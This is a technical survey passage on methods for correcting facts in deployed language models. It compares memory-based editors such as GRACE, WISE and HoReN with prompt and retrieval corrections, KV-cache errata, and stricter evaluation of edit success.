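### How GRACE stores a correction

GRACE attaches its store to one layer of a transformer. When the model gets a question wrong, GRACE saves the hidden state that enters this layer at the last token of the prompt as the key $k$. The correction is another vector, $v$, which replaces the layer's output at the same token. Hartvigsen and colleagues start from a random $v$ and adjust it with 100 steps of gradient descent so that the model gives the new answer. The correction's scope is the region within a radius $\epsilon$ of the key.

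For a new question with hidden state $h$, GRACE finds the nearest key $k_i$ by straight-line distance $d$. With $f$ as the original layer, the output is

$$\begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h, k_i) < \epsilon_i\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Each new entry starts with the same radius, $\epsilon_0$. Before adding one, GRACE measures the distance from the new key to the nearest existing key and applies one of these rules:

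- If the distance is greater than $\epsilon_i + \epsilon_0$, the two regions would not overlap, and GRACE adds the entry with radius $\epsilon_0$.
- If they would overlap and both questions have the same answer, GRACE adds nothing and widens the existing radius by $\epsilon_0$.
- If they would overlap and the answers differ, GRACE adds the entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the keys.

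Suppose the store holds the correction "Merz" for "Who is the Chancellor of Germany?", with radius 1. The rewording "Who heads the German government?" lies 0.9 from that correction's key, so it also gets the answer "Merz". The operator then corrects "Who is the Chancellor of Austria?", whose key lies 1.5 from the German one. Regions of radius 1 would overlap, and the answers differ, so GRACE cuts both radii to 0.75. The rewording, at 0.9, now falls outside the German region, so the original model answers "Scholz" again, although the operator did not edit the German correction.

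A rewording of the German question that lies between the two keys can do worse, because it may be only 0.6 from the Austrian key, and the model then names the Austrian chancellor. The cut also shrinks the German region on the side away from the Austrian key, where the two entries were not competing.

A larger radius improves generalization by catching more rewordings, but hurts locality by also catching more questions that the edit should leave alone. Hartvigsen and colleagues made 3,000 edits to a small T5 model with starting radii of 0.1 and 3.0. The larger radius did better on unseen rewordings and needed fewer keys, but it preserved less of the model's original accuracy. Layers in the middle of the model generalized better than early or late ones. No radius can catch a rewording while excluding a different question whose hidden state lies closer to the key. For example, "Who was Chancellor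 in 2023?" shares most of its words with the edited question and may well lie closer to the key than the rewording "Who heads the German government?" does.

The published rules fail when an operator corrects the same question twice, as would happen if Germany got another chancellor. The new key is identical to the old one, so the distance between them is zero, and both entries get a radius of half that distance, which is also zero. Since a match requires a distance below the radius, neither entry can ever apply. The operator would have to delete or overwrite the old entry before adding the new one.

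Widening saves space when many questions have the same answer. In one question-answering test, GRACE stored 1,000 edits under 137 keys. It needed 1,341 keys for the 1,392 corrections to GPT2-XL, where almost every answer was different. GRACE also corrects each question in isolation. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, changing the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID does not update the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic.

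### Other ways to match and correct

*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduced SERAC, which stores the text of each edit request and needs no access to the model's internals. A trained classifier estimates, for each stored edit, the probability that a new question falls within its scope. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second, smaller language model answers the question using the edit with that probability. Otherwise the original model answers. On a test set that included true-or-false questions and questions about consequences of the edits, SERAC got 91% right after ten edits, compared with 48% for MEND. The same trained editor worked on T5 models of several sizes.

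The drawback is that this method needs a set of practice edits, with examples of what each should and should not affect, and a second model whose abilities limit every corrected answer. In the question-answering test, the second model was a small T5 and the original was a large one, so corrected answers took 31 milliseconds instead of 87. In a current assistant, users would probably notice if a much smaller model took over whenever the conversation touched a corrected fact.

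WISE keeps the main model in charge of the answer. As Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, describe it, the method copies the second MLP matrix $W$ of one late layer and trains all corrections into the copy, $W'$. For a question whose vector at that layer is $k(x)$, the routing score is

$$s(x) = \left\| (W' - W)\,k(x) \right\|$$

which measures how much the copy would change the layer's output. Training pushes this score up for edited questions and down for unrelated ones. WISE uses the copy when the score exceeds the lowest score of any edit so far. One edit with a weak score therefore lowers the bar for every question.

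To reduce conflicts between edits in the copy, WISE divides the edits into groups, trains each group on a different random subset of the copy's weights, and merges the results. The copy still has a fixed size, so all the edits must share its limited space. On Llama 2 7B, WISE's reliability fell from 0.94 after 10 edits to 0.77 after 1,000, and its generalization fell from 0.88 to 0.72, while locality stayed at 1.00. GRACE, which gives each correction its own vector, kept a reliability of 0.93 after 1,000 edits, but its generalization was 0.08.

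*REPAIR* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a repair loop to WISE. The system keeps several edited copies and tracks how often each one fails. It discards the copy with the highest error rate and trains a new one on the failed corrections. The loop can repair only recorded failures, so the operator has to keep testing old corrections.

MELO, from 2023, replaces GRACE's stored vectors with small LoRA adapters. It groups the keys of edited questions into clusters, each with a centre and a radius, and links each cluster to an adapter. When a new question's key falls inside a cluster, MELO switches on that cluster's adapter. An adapter can change the model's computation in more ways than one fixed vector can, but MELO still relies on a radius to decide whether a question matches an edit.

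MEMOIR, from 2025, adds the output of a separate matrix, the residual memory, to that of an ordinary layer. The matrix starts at zero. For each edit, MEMOIR uses the strongest activations that the question produces to select a small set of the matrix's columns, and trains only those. It saves the selection, called a mask, as the key. For a new question, MEMOIR computes a mask and compares it with the saved ones. If the overlap is large enough, the matching columns contribute to the answer. Otherwise, the memory stays off. Edits for different questions mostly change different columns, so they overwrite each other less than edits trained into the same weights, though the matrix has a fixed size here too.

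RILKE adjusts the hidden state instead of replacing it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs*, give each correction a small module that turns the hidden state $h$ into

$$h' = h + R^\top(Ah + b - Rh)$$

$R$ has four rows, so the module can change $h$ in only four directions out of 4,096. During training, RILKE adds random noise to the hidden state and penalises any change in the answer, so that the module also works on paraphrases, whose hidden states differ slightly. A router then picks the stored question with the highest cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. If the similarity is below 0.9, the router applies no module.

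After 1,000 corrections with long answers, RILKE reproduced the edited answers almost word for word on Llama 3.1 8B. Each correction took 58 seconds to train, much longer than the methods timed on short facts took. Sharing a module among similar corrections cut storage from 96 to 29 MiB, but sharing works best when all the corrections are available at once. When Liu and colleagues added each group's corrections one at a time, the average similarity to the right answer fell from 1.00 to 0.74. The operator of a running service would do better to give each new correction its own module and merge the modules later.

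### Matching by angle in HoReN

In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) modify GRACE's matching. They average the hidden states over roughly the last 60% of the prompt, so the match depends less on the final word. They then scale the average to length 1, so that only its angle counts, as in RILKE. They reason that the direction of a hidden state carries the meaning, while its length varies with the wording.

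HoReN also moves the query $q$ towards similar stored keys before looking for a match. With the keys as the rows of a matrix $K$, it computes

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(\beta Kq),\qquad q' = \mathrm{norm}\left((1-\gamma)\,q + \gamma\,\mathrm{norm}(K^\top p)\right)$$

where norm scales a vector to length 1. The softmax turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the closest keys when $\beta$ is large. The query then moves a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the weighted average. This is the update rule of a Hopfield network, a kind of associative memory that completes a partial or noisy pattern by pulling it towards a stored one.

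Fang, Xie and Ran set $\beta$ to 20 and $\gamma$ to 0.1. On Llama 3.1 8B, a match requires a cosine above 0.85. If a paraphrase has a cosine of 0.82 with the right key and nearly all the weight falls on that key, one step raises the cosine to about 0.852, just enough for a match.

HoReN takes this step only once, because repeating it eventually pulls every question towards some stored correction. In tests with up to 1,000 edits, locality fell from about 0.95 with two steps to 0.6 with four and to about 0.07 with eight or more.

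The paper measured the effect of each change after 1,000 edits. Generalization was 0.07 with GRACE's matching, 0.33 with matching by angle, and 0.93 with the refinement step added. The threshold stayed the same throughout, but as the worked example shows, one refinement step can have much the same effect as lowering it from 0.85 to 0.82. A lower threshold alone might therefore have produced part of the gain. Still, the full method kept all three scores at about 0.89 or higher through 50,000 edits to short factual questions.

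HoReN also has a problem when the same question is corrected twice. The second correction adds a new entry with the same key and leaves the old one in place, and the matching rule does not favour the newer answer. Fang, Xie and Ran leave conflicts over time to future work.

| Method | What it stores for a correction | When the correction applies | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | A key, a vector and a radius | The nearest key is within its radius | The vector replaces a layer's output |
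| SERAC | The text of the edit | A classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5 | A second model answers |
| WISE | Changes to a shared copy of one matrix | The copy would change the output enough | The copy replaces the matrix |
| MELO | A cluster of keys and an adapter | The question falls inside a cluster | The adapter switches on |
| MEMOIR | A mask and some columns of an added matrix | The new mask overlaps a saved one | The columns add to the output |
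| RILKE | A key and a four-direction module | The best cosine is at least 0.9 | The module adjusts the hidden state |
| HoReN | A key and a vector | The cosine exceeds a threshold after one refinement step | The vector adds to the output |

### How the matching fails

The most common failure is a missed paraphrase. In tests by Fang, Xie and Ran on four models, GRACE's generalization never rose above 0.06, even though its locality was perfect. Crowding can't be the main reason, because Wang, Li and colleagues measured a generalization of only 0.36 after a single GRACE edit, when there was no second entry to shrink the radius. Most paraphrases must have fallen outside the radius from the start.

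A question can also reach the wrong entry. Wang, Wang and colleagues report a failure of earlier methods in which an edit set 2006 as the launch year of an athletics competition, and the model then answered "2006" when asked when season 5 of the show *Ruby* came out. RILKE made a subtler mistake when a question about the singer Rich Brightman's career was reworded with the verb "characterize". It sent the question to a module for musical style, and the answer described his genre instead of his reputation. Such an answer looks fluent and relevant to a user, so the error is harder to notice than a missed match.

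How often this happens depends on how closely other questions resemble the edited ones. RILKE applied no correction to more than 98% of 5,000 general exam questions, but few of those would resemble a question about a particular person's career. Liu and colleagues also compared a question about Bae Geu-rin's fashion achievements with a paraphrase and with a question about William Watson's achievements in medicine. The similarity was 0.98 for the paraphrase and 0.93 for the Watson question, both above the 0.9 threshold. If Watson had no entry of his own, a question about him could therefore trigger the correction about Bae.

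HoReN shows the same weakness. After 1,000 edits, its locality was 0.99 on ZsRE, where the control questions are unrelated to the edits, but 0.65 on WikiBigEdit, where the control questions share subjects and relations with the edited facts. After an operator corrects the Chancellor's name, users will also ask the model plenty of questions about the Chancellor's age, party and predecessor, so the WikiBigEdit figure is the better guide to locality in deployment.

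A classifier compares an edit with a question more accurately when it reads both texts together. SERAC's faster classifier turns each text into a single vector, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that these vectors may barely differ between a report of 105,000 deaths and one of 111,000. A slower classifier that processes both texts at once raised the success rate on the harder questions from about 94% to 98%. On a fact-checking task, however, it correctly left alone only 71% of the claims that closely resembled an edit but did not follow from it.

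More entries mean more chances of a wrong match. With 1,000 corrections in 306 shared modules, RILKE sent more than 93% of paraphrases to the right module. With 15,000 ZsRE corrections, the nearest key was the right one only 51% of the time, and the right shared module was chosen 79% of the time. The two tests used different questions, so size may not explain the whole drop. RankRAG, a document-retrieval method that re-ranks its results, ranked the right entry first 48% of the time on the same 15,000 corrections, which suggests that many of these questions are hard for any method to tell apart.

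Results also depend on the type of model. GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks. HoReN therefore had to attach its store to an attention layer, and its generalization after 10,000 edits was 0.66, compared with 0.89 or more on the other models in that test.

### Lookup time and memory

Comparing a question with every key takes work proportional to the number of keys, but a graphics processor can make thousands of comparisons at once. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that GRACE slowed a small T5 model by a factor of 1.32, and the factor stayed the same as the store grew to about 4,500 entries. The slowdown was larger in tests by Fang, Xie and Ran. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, a query took 100 milliseconds with GRACE or HoReN and 30 with WISE or AlphaEdit. On a model with 32 billion weights, it took 330 milliseconds with GRACE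 or HoReN and 80 to 90 with WISE or AlphaEdit.

Such a delay matters less for long answers. RILKE added 0.04 seconds to the 5.64 seconds that Llama 3.1 8B took to write 256 tokens. The lookup would noticeably slow a service that mostly gives one-word answers, but probably not a chat assistant.

HoReN stores about 4.1 million numbers for every 1,000 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, while WISE adds a fixed 58.7 million, so Fang, Xie and Ran estimate that HoReN becomes larger than WISE at 14,000 to 15,000 edits. Their count leaves out HoReN's keys, which would roughly double its size and lower that threshold to about 7,000 edits. Even with keys, 50,000 entries would take about 0.8 GB at 16 bits per number, compared with 16 GB for the model. SERAC needs about 3 KB per edit, plus the fixed size of its classifier and second model. Memory is therefore unlikely to limit the number of corrections before wrong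 matches do.

### Pronunciation corrections in a speech system

The same design works outside text. *FlowEdit* (Singh, Singh and Mathur, 2026) uses it to correct how a frozen text-to-speech model pronounces names. A user supplies a recording of the name spoken correctly, and FlowEdit looks for a small change to the vectors representing the name in the input text that makes the model's speech match the recording. This takes about 15 seconds on an A100. The store keeps the name's average vector as the key and the change as the correction.

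At each word, FlowEdit retrieves a weighted mix of the stored corrections, and a gate scales the mix down when no stored correction is similar. The mix lets a correction for "Linux" also apply to "Linux's". On 312 proper names from 18 language families, the share of wrong speech sounds fell from 42.5% to 3.1%. Errors on ordinary speech stayed at 4.1%, but rose to 5.8% without the gate.

The published formula for the gate can't be complete. With the stated settings, the gate would let through less than 1% of the correction even for a perfect match. The reported results must come from a version with different scaling, and anyone reproducing them would need the code.

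One bank of corrections can serve all users because the corrections apply to the text rather than to a particular voice. Singh and colleagues learned each correction from one speaker and applied it to 11 others, and the error rate rose only from 3.1% to 3.6%. When they added artificial entries to simulate a growing bank, the error rate rose from 3.1% with 500 entries to 5.2% with 5,000 and 6.8% with 10,000, and lookup time rose from under 35 milliseconds to 112. They suggest splitting banks of more than 5,000 entries by subject or language family.

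Sharing corrections causes a problem when users disagree. Two people named Andrea may pronounce the name differently, and both may be right. When a new key is almost identical to a stored one, FlowEdit blends the new correction into the old one with a moving average instead of adding an entry. The second Andrea's correction would therefore change how the system pronounces the first Andrea's name, and the blend might suit neither of them.

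## Supplying the correction in the prompt or by retrieval

The operator can also leave the model unchanged and add a correction, such as "Friedrich Merz has been Chancellor of Germany since May 2025", to the text the model reads. A system prompt supplies the correction in every conversation, while a search system supplies it only when a question seems to need it.

Corrections in plain text are the easiest kind to audit and undo. Anyone on the staff can read them, and a log can record which ones the model received before each answer. Deleting a correction removes it from every new conversation, although conversations already under way may still contain it. The text can also include dates and conditions, and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) prefers prepended facts to MEMIT partly because they need no fixed structure. The method also works on a model that the operator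 can reach only through an API. However, it is hard to get the model to use the text, and to use it only where it applies.

### Facts and worked examples in the prompt

Researchers call this in-context editing. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions on CounterFact's deliberately false statements. The simplest version puts the new fact before the question. This made the new answer more likely than the old one in 55.3% of cases with Llama 3.2 3B, but in only 36.3% with Mistral 7B.

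IKE, a method from 2023, adds examples to the prompt that show which facts the change should affect. If the new fact is that the newest iPhone is the iPhone 17, a "copy" example states that fact, an "update" example rephrases it, and a "retain" example gives a related fact that should stay the same, such as the name of the newest iPad. With these examples, success rose to 78.0% on Llama and 58.0% on Mistral.

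However, *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that too many unhelpful retain examples lengthen the prompt and push the model back to its outdated answer. Its method, DR-IKE, trains a retriever to choose the retain examples but rewards it only when the edit succeeds, so the retriever learns to discard most of these examples. On Llama, edit success reached 85.0%, but the share of neighbouring facts preserved fell from 52.0% with IKE to 34.7%.

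Wang, Jiang and colleagues' own method, MO-IKE, lets a small network build the prompt one example at a time, choosing from all three kinds or stopping. During training, the network earns a reward of

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{edit right}] - \lambda_{P}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{paraphrase wrong}] - \lambda_{R}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{neighbour wrong}]$$

where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the two $\lambda$ values set the penalties. On Llama, this gave 92.0% success, 79.0% on paraphrases and 57.7% on neighbouring facts. A network trained with Llama worked equally well on Mistral, so an operator might be able to keep it when the base model changes. But the new answer still displaced the true one in about four of ten neighbouring questions. Frozen weights therefore don't guarantee locality, because anything in the prompt can affect any answer.

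### Retrieving a correction only when it applies

He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating*, argue that developers should make small updates by retrieving corrections rather than editing the model. Their method, selective contextual reasoning (SCR), keeps corrections as sentences in a store. For each question, a retriever compares vectors and returns the few closest sentences. The model then picks the one that bears on the question or replies that none does. If it picks one, a second prompt tells it to answer from that updated fact. Otherwise, it receives only the question.

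The model's check handles a problem that GRACE's radius can't. A question about Leonardo DiCaprio's mother lies very close to a correction about his citizenship, but a model given both can detect that the correction doesn't answer the question.

He and colleagues compared SCR with ten editing methods on three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights. They applied all the edits one after another, then had the model generate answers freely and checked whether the first 30 tokens contained the answer each edit called for. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B after 839 edits that supplied false facts about well-known subjects.

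| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 7.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| WISE | 1.9 | 2.4 | 88.7 | 6.4 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| SCR | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |

SCR was the only method that did well on reliability, generalization and locality together. GRACE was slightly more reliable, but it failed on almost every paraphrase. SCR was weaker on the older Llama 2, where its reliability was 52.3%, so its performance depends heavily on how well the model uses the corrections in its prompt.

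Even SCR answered only about a third of the portability questions correctly, possibly in part because of flaws in the test. In one of the paper's example questions, an edit makes DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, but the expected answer for "Di Caprio" is still the USA, so a model that applied the edit properly would be marked wrong.

The results are good evidence for retrieval, but they don't justify abandoning editing. ROME and MEMIT were not designed for hundreds of separate edits in a row. AlphaEdit scored zero on Llama 2, which He and colleagues attribute to settings tuned for Llama 3. The fine-tuning in the comparison also took one fact at a time, a practice that LocFT-BF later dropped. The largest store held only 1,301 corrections, each a clean sentence, whereas a search over ordinary documents has more chances to go wrong. WikiBigEdit compares the two approaches on a much larger scale.

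Wang, Jiang and colleagues, who work on editing, argue that retrieval supplements what a model knows, while editing overwrites particular facts and protects the rest. They cite a survey that calls retrieval unsuitable for targeted updates. However, SCR's 98.0% locality suggests that retrieval can make such updates too, at least with a small store. MO-IKE itself changes only the prompt.

A better objection is that SCR needs a search and an extra call to the model for every question, including the great majority that no correction affects. The result also depends on how well the retriever works. On a second set of questions, ZsRE, replacing the retriever with a weaker one lowered Llama 3.1's reliability from 78.9% to 73.5%.

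### RECIPE's learned prompts

*Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RECIPE, which shortens the added text to the length of three tokens. A small trained network converts the correction into three vectors of the kind that normally represent words, though these need not correspond to any real words. The server places the vectors before the question, which leads the frozen model to give the new answer.

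The same network produces a vector $r_j$ for finding each correction and a vector $q$ for each question. Instead of a fixed similarity threshold, RECIPE learns one more vector, $r_\Theta$, which it calls the Knowledge Sentinel. It uses the best-matching correction only if

$$q^\top r_j > q^\top r_\Theta$$

so the threshold varies with the question. Training pulls questions towards their own corrections, and pulls unrelated questions towards the sentinel.

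After 1,000 edits to Llama 2 7B on ZsRE, RECIPE scored 96.3% on reliability, 95.3% on generalization and nearly 100% on locality. Its reliability was still 93.8% after 10,000 edits. Adding a correction took 8 milliseconds. Answering took 60 milliseconds, about the same as for a model with edited weights, which does no search. GRACE took 94 milliseconds to answer.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the three vectors with the plain words of the correction. Reliability after 1,000 edits, averaged over three sets of questions, fell to 27.4%, compared with 27.3% for an unedited model. They conclude that putting the raw fact in front of the question doesn't make a model follow it. Yet SCR supplied plain text to a Llama 2 chat model and reached 79.8% on ZsRE. The difference is probably because SCR's prompt includes an instruction to answer from the updated fact, whereas the stripped-down RECIPE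 just placed a statement before the question.

RECIPE loses some of the advantages of text. Nobody can read the three vectors, so an auditor has to rely on the sentence they came from. The operator also has to retrain the network for each new model. Corrections are still easy to remove, because each one remains a separate entry.

### When the model keeps its old answer

A model given the correct text can still answer from its weights. How often this happens depends heavily on how the text is written. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied text in 94% to 100% of cases when nothing else prompted their own answer. Earlier work that the paper reviews found that models agreed with fluent passages written to support a new answer 96% of the time, but followed the text less often when researchers only swapped one name for another in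 an existing passage. An operator would therefore do better to write two or three coherent sentences about Merz taking office than to replace "Scholz" in an old article.

The facts that most need correcting seem to be the hardest to correct this way. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text was least likely to persuade models about facts that change over time or are disputed. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted the model's resistance better than how well known it was. Training data may name several chancellors, each correct at the time of writing, and the researchers expected such contradictions to leave the model unstable.

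*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* describes two ways a model can fail to use a correction supplied in the prompt. Some attention heads that copy from the prompt can stop attending to the correction during generation, or the feed-forward layers can add the stored answer on top of it. Switching off the heads that favour memory may not be a reliable remedy, because *Memory vs. Context* (2026) cites evidence that heads can change roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

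Text in the prompt can also influence a model's answers too much. In another experiment reviewed in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, models that could answer a question correctly without added text failed to give that answer in more than 60% of cases when the prompt included an unrelated passage. This is one reason not to put every correction in the system prompt. Another is length, since a thousand corrections of 30 tokens each would add 30,000 tokens to every request.

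Retrieval also has a problem when the store holds both the correction and an old article naming Scholz. He et al. say that SCR prioritizes the newest knowledge, but its published prompts have no field for dates. The operator should delete the old entry or date both entries.

### Correcting a long shared prompt

*Models Take Notes at Prefill* compared rewriting a field early in a long shop policy with appending the new value. The cache hit rate was 1.0% with rewriting and 98.5% with appending. With rewriting, the server could handle about 1.5 requests per second, and the slowest tenth of requests waited at least 22 to 55 seconds for their first token, depending on load. Appending cut their minimum wait to between 0.09 and 1 second. It also raised throughput 1.6 times at two requests per second and 14.5 times at full load.

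A hit rate as low as 1.0% implies that the field differed from one request to the next. Rewriting the line about the Chancellor once requires much less computation, because the server processes the new prompt once and can then reuse the result across requests. Appending matters most for information such as an order's status or a customer's permissions, and for conversations already in progress.

Replacing only the cached keys and values of a changed field can leave the model's decision uncorrected. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* tested this with a policy that allows refunds for verified administrators and requires staff to escalate requests from suspended users. After the account changed from verified to suspended, the researchers updated only that field in the cache, and the model still acted as if the account were verified. Recomputing the cache for everything after the field fixed the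 decision.

This happens because the model computes the consequence of the field while processing the prompt. Attention carries the result, roughly "verified, so proceed", to later tokens, often punctuation and line breaks, where the cache stores it. The model's decision then depends mostly on those tokens, and the field's own cache entries account for under 1% of it in the main tests. In three models, transferring the cache of eight later tokens recovered 74% to 79% of the effect of a full update, while eight random tokens recovered at most 3.5%. The researchers also inserted a false conclusion into the cache, and the model followed it even though the field still indicated the opposite.

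A correction added at the end has to override a conclusion already in the cache. The recommended correction is one line, placed just before the decision, that gives the new value and states that it replaces any earlier one. On eight tasks with Qwen3 8B, this produced the right decision every time, using about 12% of the computation of a full update. Plain wording worked best, and telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and think again lowered the probability of a safe decision from about 1.0 to 0.81.

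The erratum alone was not enough in a real retail policy where the field was deep in a long text and its corrected value had to reverse the decision. There the researchers added the erratum and also updated the field's cache entries, the combination they recommend as the default. However, they measured throughput with the erratum alone, which works on any server with prefix caching. Updating the cache entries requires changes to the server.

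Models that reason step by step can also reread the field before answering. With reasoning switched on, updating the field alone was enough for Qwen3 8B, though in one recorded case the reasoning grew from 249 tokens to 926.

The same study tried weight edits for a change in one customer's order. ROME and a LoRA adapter both produced the right decision for that order, but they also wrongly changed the decision for every other customer whose order was still pending. In the Chancellor example, the operator wants the change to reach every user. The more worrying result is that five of ten unrelated decisions also changed.

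Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, repair the cache without adding an erratum. They found that stored values differ most just after the changed passage and much less further on. PatchKV therefore recomputes a stretch of text after the change, plus a few distant blocks that received strong attention earlier, and reuses the rest. Adding those distant blocks raised the share of continuations identical to those from a full update from 81–87% to 95–97%. In tests on three models, PatchKV produced the first token 2.5 to 3.9 times faster than recomputing all the later text. Reusing the old cache without repair lowered answer quality by 7 to 89 points on a 100-point scale.

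In several tests that replaced earlier text with a shorter summary, PatchKV scored higher than full recomputation. The researchers suggest that the reused cache still held details the summary had dropped. Such leftover information helps when the old text was right, but it could bring back the wrong answer when an operator is correcting an error.

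## Whether a single correction holds in ordinary use

Most published success rates for editing come from a test that is easier than answering a user. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three standard collections, and tested each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing. Correcting real errors is closer to an operator's work than inserting CounterFact's deliberately false statements. They tried six methods on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and restored the original weights before each edit so that no edit could damage another.

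On the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the average success rate was 96.8% on the usual test but 38.5% when the model had to answer as it would in ordinary use. FT-M, the fine-tuning method, did best at 61.1%, followed by ROME (58.5%), MEMIT (55.2%), MEND (33.3%), WISE (21.6%) and GRACE (1.2%). The new questions explain little of the drop, since average success across the three models fell almost as far on the older ZsRE questions, from 95.6% to 43.8%.

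### Four differences between the tests

The usual test gives the model only the question, worded exactly as in the edit request. It uses teacher forcing, so the model predicts each word of the answer from the correct earlier words instead of its own. It cuts the output off at the length of the right answer and scores the share of tokens that match. The realistic test puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops on its own, and uses a second model to judge whether the answer is right.

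The usual test, which uses teacher forcing, can give a high score to a correction that fails in ordinary use. Suppose the new answer is "Friedrich Merz, leader of the CDU", and count each word as one token. The edited model begins with "Olaf" and, left alone, would continue with "Scholz". Under teacher forcing, the tester records one error, replaces "Olaf" with "Friedrich" and has the model predict the next word. The model then produces "Merz, leader of the CDU" and scores five out of six, or 83%, although a user would have read "Olaf Scholz".

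If the new answer is just "Friedrich Merz" and the model writes "Friedrich Merz of the SPD, who succeeded Angela Merkel", the tester cuts the output off after two words and scores it 100%.

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on 3,000 QAEdit questions, varying the four conditions separately. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and the figures are percentages.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
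|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| With a model as judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Without the length limit | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every method except GRACE, the largest loss comes in the last row, where the model has to stop by itself. Some of the extra text is harmless, as when one edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, kept repeating Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name. Other continuations are false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd" in reply to a question about April Fools' Day. Both kinds lower the score on the realistic test, so the 38.5% understates how often an edited model at least begins with the right answer.

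GRACE loses most of its score when an instruction comes before the question, probably because the instruction shifts the hidden state out of range of the stored key. Without an instruction, GRACE scored 99.6% even when the model wrote its own answer up to the length limit. This may be why He and colleagues measured 95.4% reliability for the same method. An operator could avoid part of the problem by computing each key with the service's system prompt in place, but users would still word their questions differently.

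Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits in a row, as a running service might. The average success rate across six methods fell to 9.3%, because later edits disturb earlier ones. FT-M succeeded 40.5% of the time, while the other five methods averaged about 3%.

Later studies have only partly adopted stricter tests. *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) still counts a CounterFact edit as successful if the new answer is merely more probable than the old one. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses a judge that rejects incomplete, padded and repeated answers. The choice of test can greatly change a method's score. When Jung and colleagues used AlphaEdit to make a long series of edits to Qwen2.5 7B, it scored 98.6% on the edited questions with teacher forcing and 20.1% without it.

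### Questions with "not" in them

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested whether an edited model takes account of the words between the subject and the answer. One edit changes the mother language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model should then complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but not when the sentence ends in "is not". The researchers also edited models with the negated sentence and then tested both forms.

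Liu and colleagues ran nine locate-then-edit methods on two models and four datasets, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. With AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B and CounterFact statements, the model gave the new answer to 95.6% of ordinary sentences and 73.1% of negated ones after ordinary edits. After negated edits, it gave the new answer to 83.0% of ordinary sentences and 96.0% of negated ones. They then computed a corrected score by taking the average rate when the edit and test sentences were both ordinary or both negated, and subtracting the average rate when only one was negated. AlphaEdit scored 17.8 points, and the nine methods ranged from 15.8 to 26.1.

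Liu and colleagues conclude that these edits probably work through shortcuts, much as an adversarial attack forces a chosen output with a tiny change to the input. They also doubt that the approach can be made sound.

How these methods work supports the idea of a shortcut. They compute the key from the subject's last token, here "Darrieux". The model processes that token before it reaches "is" or "is not", so only later computation can depend on which of the two appears.

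Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, found that edited models make a similar error on other questions about the edited subject. After a MEMIT edit, models favoured the new answer in 70% to 75% of questions about a different property of the same subject, compared with 18% to 21% of questions about the same property of a different subject. For example, a model edited to name Friedrich Merz as Chancellor of Germany might also answer "Friedrich Merz" when a user asks which city the chancellor works in.

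The evidence against the whole approach is weaker. On one of the four datasets, Wiki-Counterfact, the edited Llama 3 model gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated sentences, so an edited model can handle negation correctly. Its success rate on ordinary sentences was also lower there, at 65% to 78%. The main comparison includes no unedited model, so it is hard to separate the effect of editing from any trouble the models already had with negation. The 2,000 edits may themselves have damaged the models. And because the real Darrieux spoke French, "is not English" is true, and a model could produce it from its original knowledge.

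In a second test, which avoids negation, Liu and colleagues asked edited models whether the new statement was true or false. After MEMIT edits with CounterFact, Qwen2.5 7B completed 93.4% of the sentences with the new answer but called only 37.3% of the same statements true. Guessing would give 50%, so the old fact seems to have influenced its judgement. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) offers an explanation. It found that the original facts remain encoded in the edited model, and that excessive attention created by the edit keeps them from surfacing.

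### What else has to change

When Merz replaces Scholz as Chancellor, the answers about the Chancellor's party, spouse and predecessor must change too. The spouse changes from Britta Ernst to Charlotte Merz. The answer to "Who preceded the current Chancellor?" changes from Angela Merkel to Olaf Scholz, so the model must still be able to give the old name in answer to a different question.

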